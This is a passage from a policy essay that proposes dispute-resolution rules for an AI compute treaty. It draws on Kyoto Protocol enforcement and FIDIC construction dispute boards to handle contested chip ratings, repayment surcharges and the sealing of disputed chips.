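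Three smaller Kyoto rules would also be useful for chips. The enforcement branch screened most complaints within three weeks and rejected any that were trivial or unsupported. Similar screening would stop many bad-faith challenges to chip ratings. A country could also submit a revised estimate later, which replaced the adjusted one if the reviewers accepted it. And a ruling on a country's emission limit stayed in force during an appeal, so appealing did not delay it, unlike at the WTO. Disputed adjustments, however, apparently did not take effect until the branch decided. For a chip, the provisional rating should take effect as soon as the complaint passes the screening.

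### Construction boards: comply now, argue later

Large building projects often use standard contracts from FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers. The owner and contractor may disagree about who should pay for bad ground or a late delivery, and stopping work for years while arbitrators decide would hurt both. The contracts therefore provide for a board of one or three independent members, who normally have 84 days to decide a dispute.

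A party that dislikes the decision has 28 days to give notice that it is dissatisfied, or the decision becomes final. If it gives notice, it can go to arbitration, but it must obey the board in the meantime. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that under the 2017 contract any payment the board orders is due immediately, and that arbitration can begin 28 days after the notice. According to Fenwick Elliott's *The 2017 FIDIC dispute resolution procedure*, the 2017 contracts also make the project engineer's rulings binding for the time being. A party may therefore have to comply with more than one provisional decision before a final one.

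The final answer can come long after the provisional one. In a case described by Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2017), a board ruled that the completed works should count as handed over in January 2009. Neither party objected to that ruling, but both objected to the board's rulings on later claims for extra time, extra costs and damages for delay. Arbitrators decided those claims in January 2014, giving the contractor nine more months and compensation.

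Losing parties sometimes refuse to pay. A table of cases compiled by Howard Kennedy (2024), another law firm, includes one in which the losing party had sent its notices of dissatisfaction but never started an arbitration. The court found no defence that warranted a trial and ordered that party to comply with the board's decision. No court has that power over two states, so enforcing a compute treaty would depend on the register of ratings and on how the other government might respond.

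A standing board for chips could issue a provisional rating within 84 days, and that rating would apply until an expert or a panel changed it. Neither government could keep its own figure in force by stalling, although one of them would usually still prefer the board's figure to the final rating it expected. The treaty would need another default for the first 84 days, but an error of 263,000 H100-equivalents over that time equals only about three weeks of computing by a full stockpile. The board members should know both governments before any dispute begins, as the best construction boards know the project, because finding and briefing three neutral chip engineers would take more than a week.

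### Repaying a surplus

Provisional decisions work well in construction partly because an overpaid party returns the difference, with interest, if the arbitrators disagree with the board. The nearest equivalent for chips is to reduce the owner's cap after the decision. If China had run 263,000 H100-equivalents too many for 21 months, the excess computing would equal 5.5 months of work by a full stockpile. China could offset that by running about 15% below its cap for three years.

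Repaying exactly what it gained would leave the owner no worse off for having stalled, so there should be a surcharge. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit owed 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every tonne of excess. With the same factor, China would have to run about 20% below its cap for the three years. How large the factor should be depends on the probability c that the owner stays in the treaty and really repays:

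repayment factor > 1 ÷ c

If a government sees a 20% chance that the treaty will collapse before it has to repay, the repayment factor must exceed 1.25 to remove the gain from stalling. At a 50% chance, it must exceed 2. Canada's emissions were far above its Kyoto Protocol target, but it avoided a similar repayment by giving notice in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol.

A wrongful challenge also needs a remedy. If 0.77 applied for 21 months and 0.61 proved right, the treaty could reduce the American cap by the same 208,000 H100-equivalents for 21 months. This would restore the balance between the two countries, keep both under the limit, and give the United States a reason to challenge only when it expects to win. Letting China exceed its cap for a while would also compensate it, but would put the world's total above the treaty's limits because of an American mistake. Reducing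 the American cap would punish honest mistakes too, so the reduction should apply only to the part of the claim that lies outside the test's margin of error.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Whether a later cut makes up for exceeding the cap depends on what the cap is for. If the two governments mainly worry about the number of AI agents at work, running fewer later fairly compensates for having run too many. The same reasoning supported Kyoto's requirement to make up for excess emissions later, because a tonne less of carbon dioxide next year roughly offsets a tonne too many this year.

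It is different if they worry about what a large training run might produce. A run that would take a full legal stockpile 100 days takes about 79 days with 26% more computing power. The owner can shut down its surplus chips afterwards, but it keeps the model and anything its researchers learned from training it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, or gives its owner a lasting lead, a lower cap in later years will not undo that. Similarly, the return of sanctions on Iran did not remove any of the uranium it had enriched while the dispute process was stalled.

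A shortfall is easier to correct, because the owner can switch the idle chips on later. But the owner doesn't get the lost months back, and China could fairly say that after a year at 21% below its limit, it might lose a lead just as permanently. The strongest reason to prefer a shortfall is that it keeps total computing power below the limit both governments chose. If each inflated its ratings of the other's chips by 20%, both would run about 833,000 H100-equivalents, and the balance between them wouldn't change. If the owner's figure applied instead and each government understated its own chips, both would exceed the limit.

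The parties could put a number on this preference. Let p be the probability that the higher rating is correct, and w how many times worse they consider a surplus than a shortfall of the same size. For the 910C, the higher figure is then the better default if:

p × w × 263,000 > (1 − p) × 208,000

If both errors are equally bad, the higher figure is the better choice whenever it has more than a 44% chance of being right. If a surplus is three times as bad, 21% is enough. The published evidence for the 910C puts the chance well above both thresholds, but nobody outside the company knows much about a new chip, so the choice there could depend on the weight w.

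Sealing the disputed chips could often avoid the worst of both errors. The dispute is only about the last 343,000 or so of the 910Cs that China could own at a rating of 0.61. China could keep these in place, switched off under inspectors' seals, and start them within days if its rating proved right. The idle chips would cost it money, but it would not have to sell or scrap them. A less strict version would let the chips run existing models but not train new ones, though inspectors would then have to tell the two uses apart reliably.

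Chips already in service need slightly different treatment from new ones. If an adopted rating of 0.61 were challenged, applying 0.77 immediately would force China to shut down a fifth of its stockpile over an unproven complaint. It would be fairer to freeze the number of 910Cs once the complaint passed the screening, and to seal the disputed chips only after the board's 84 days, if the board found for the higher rating. New chips are not yet in use, so the conservative estimate could apply to them from the first day.
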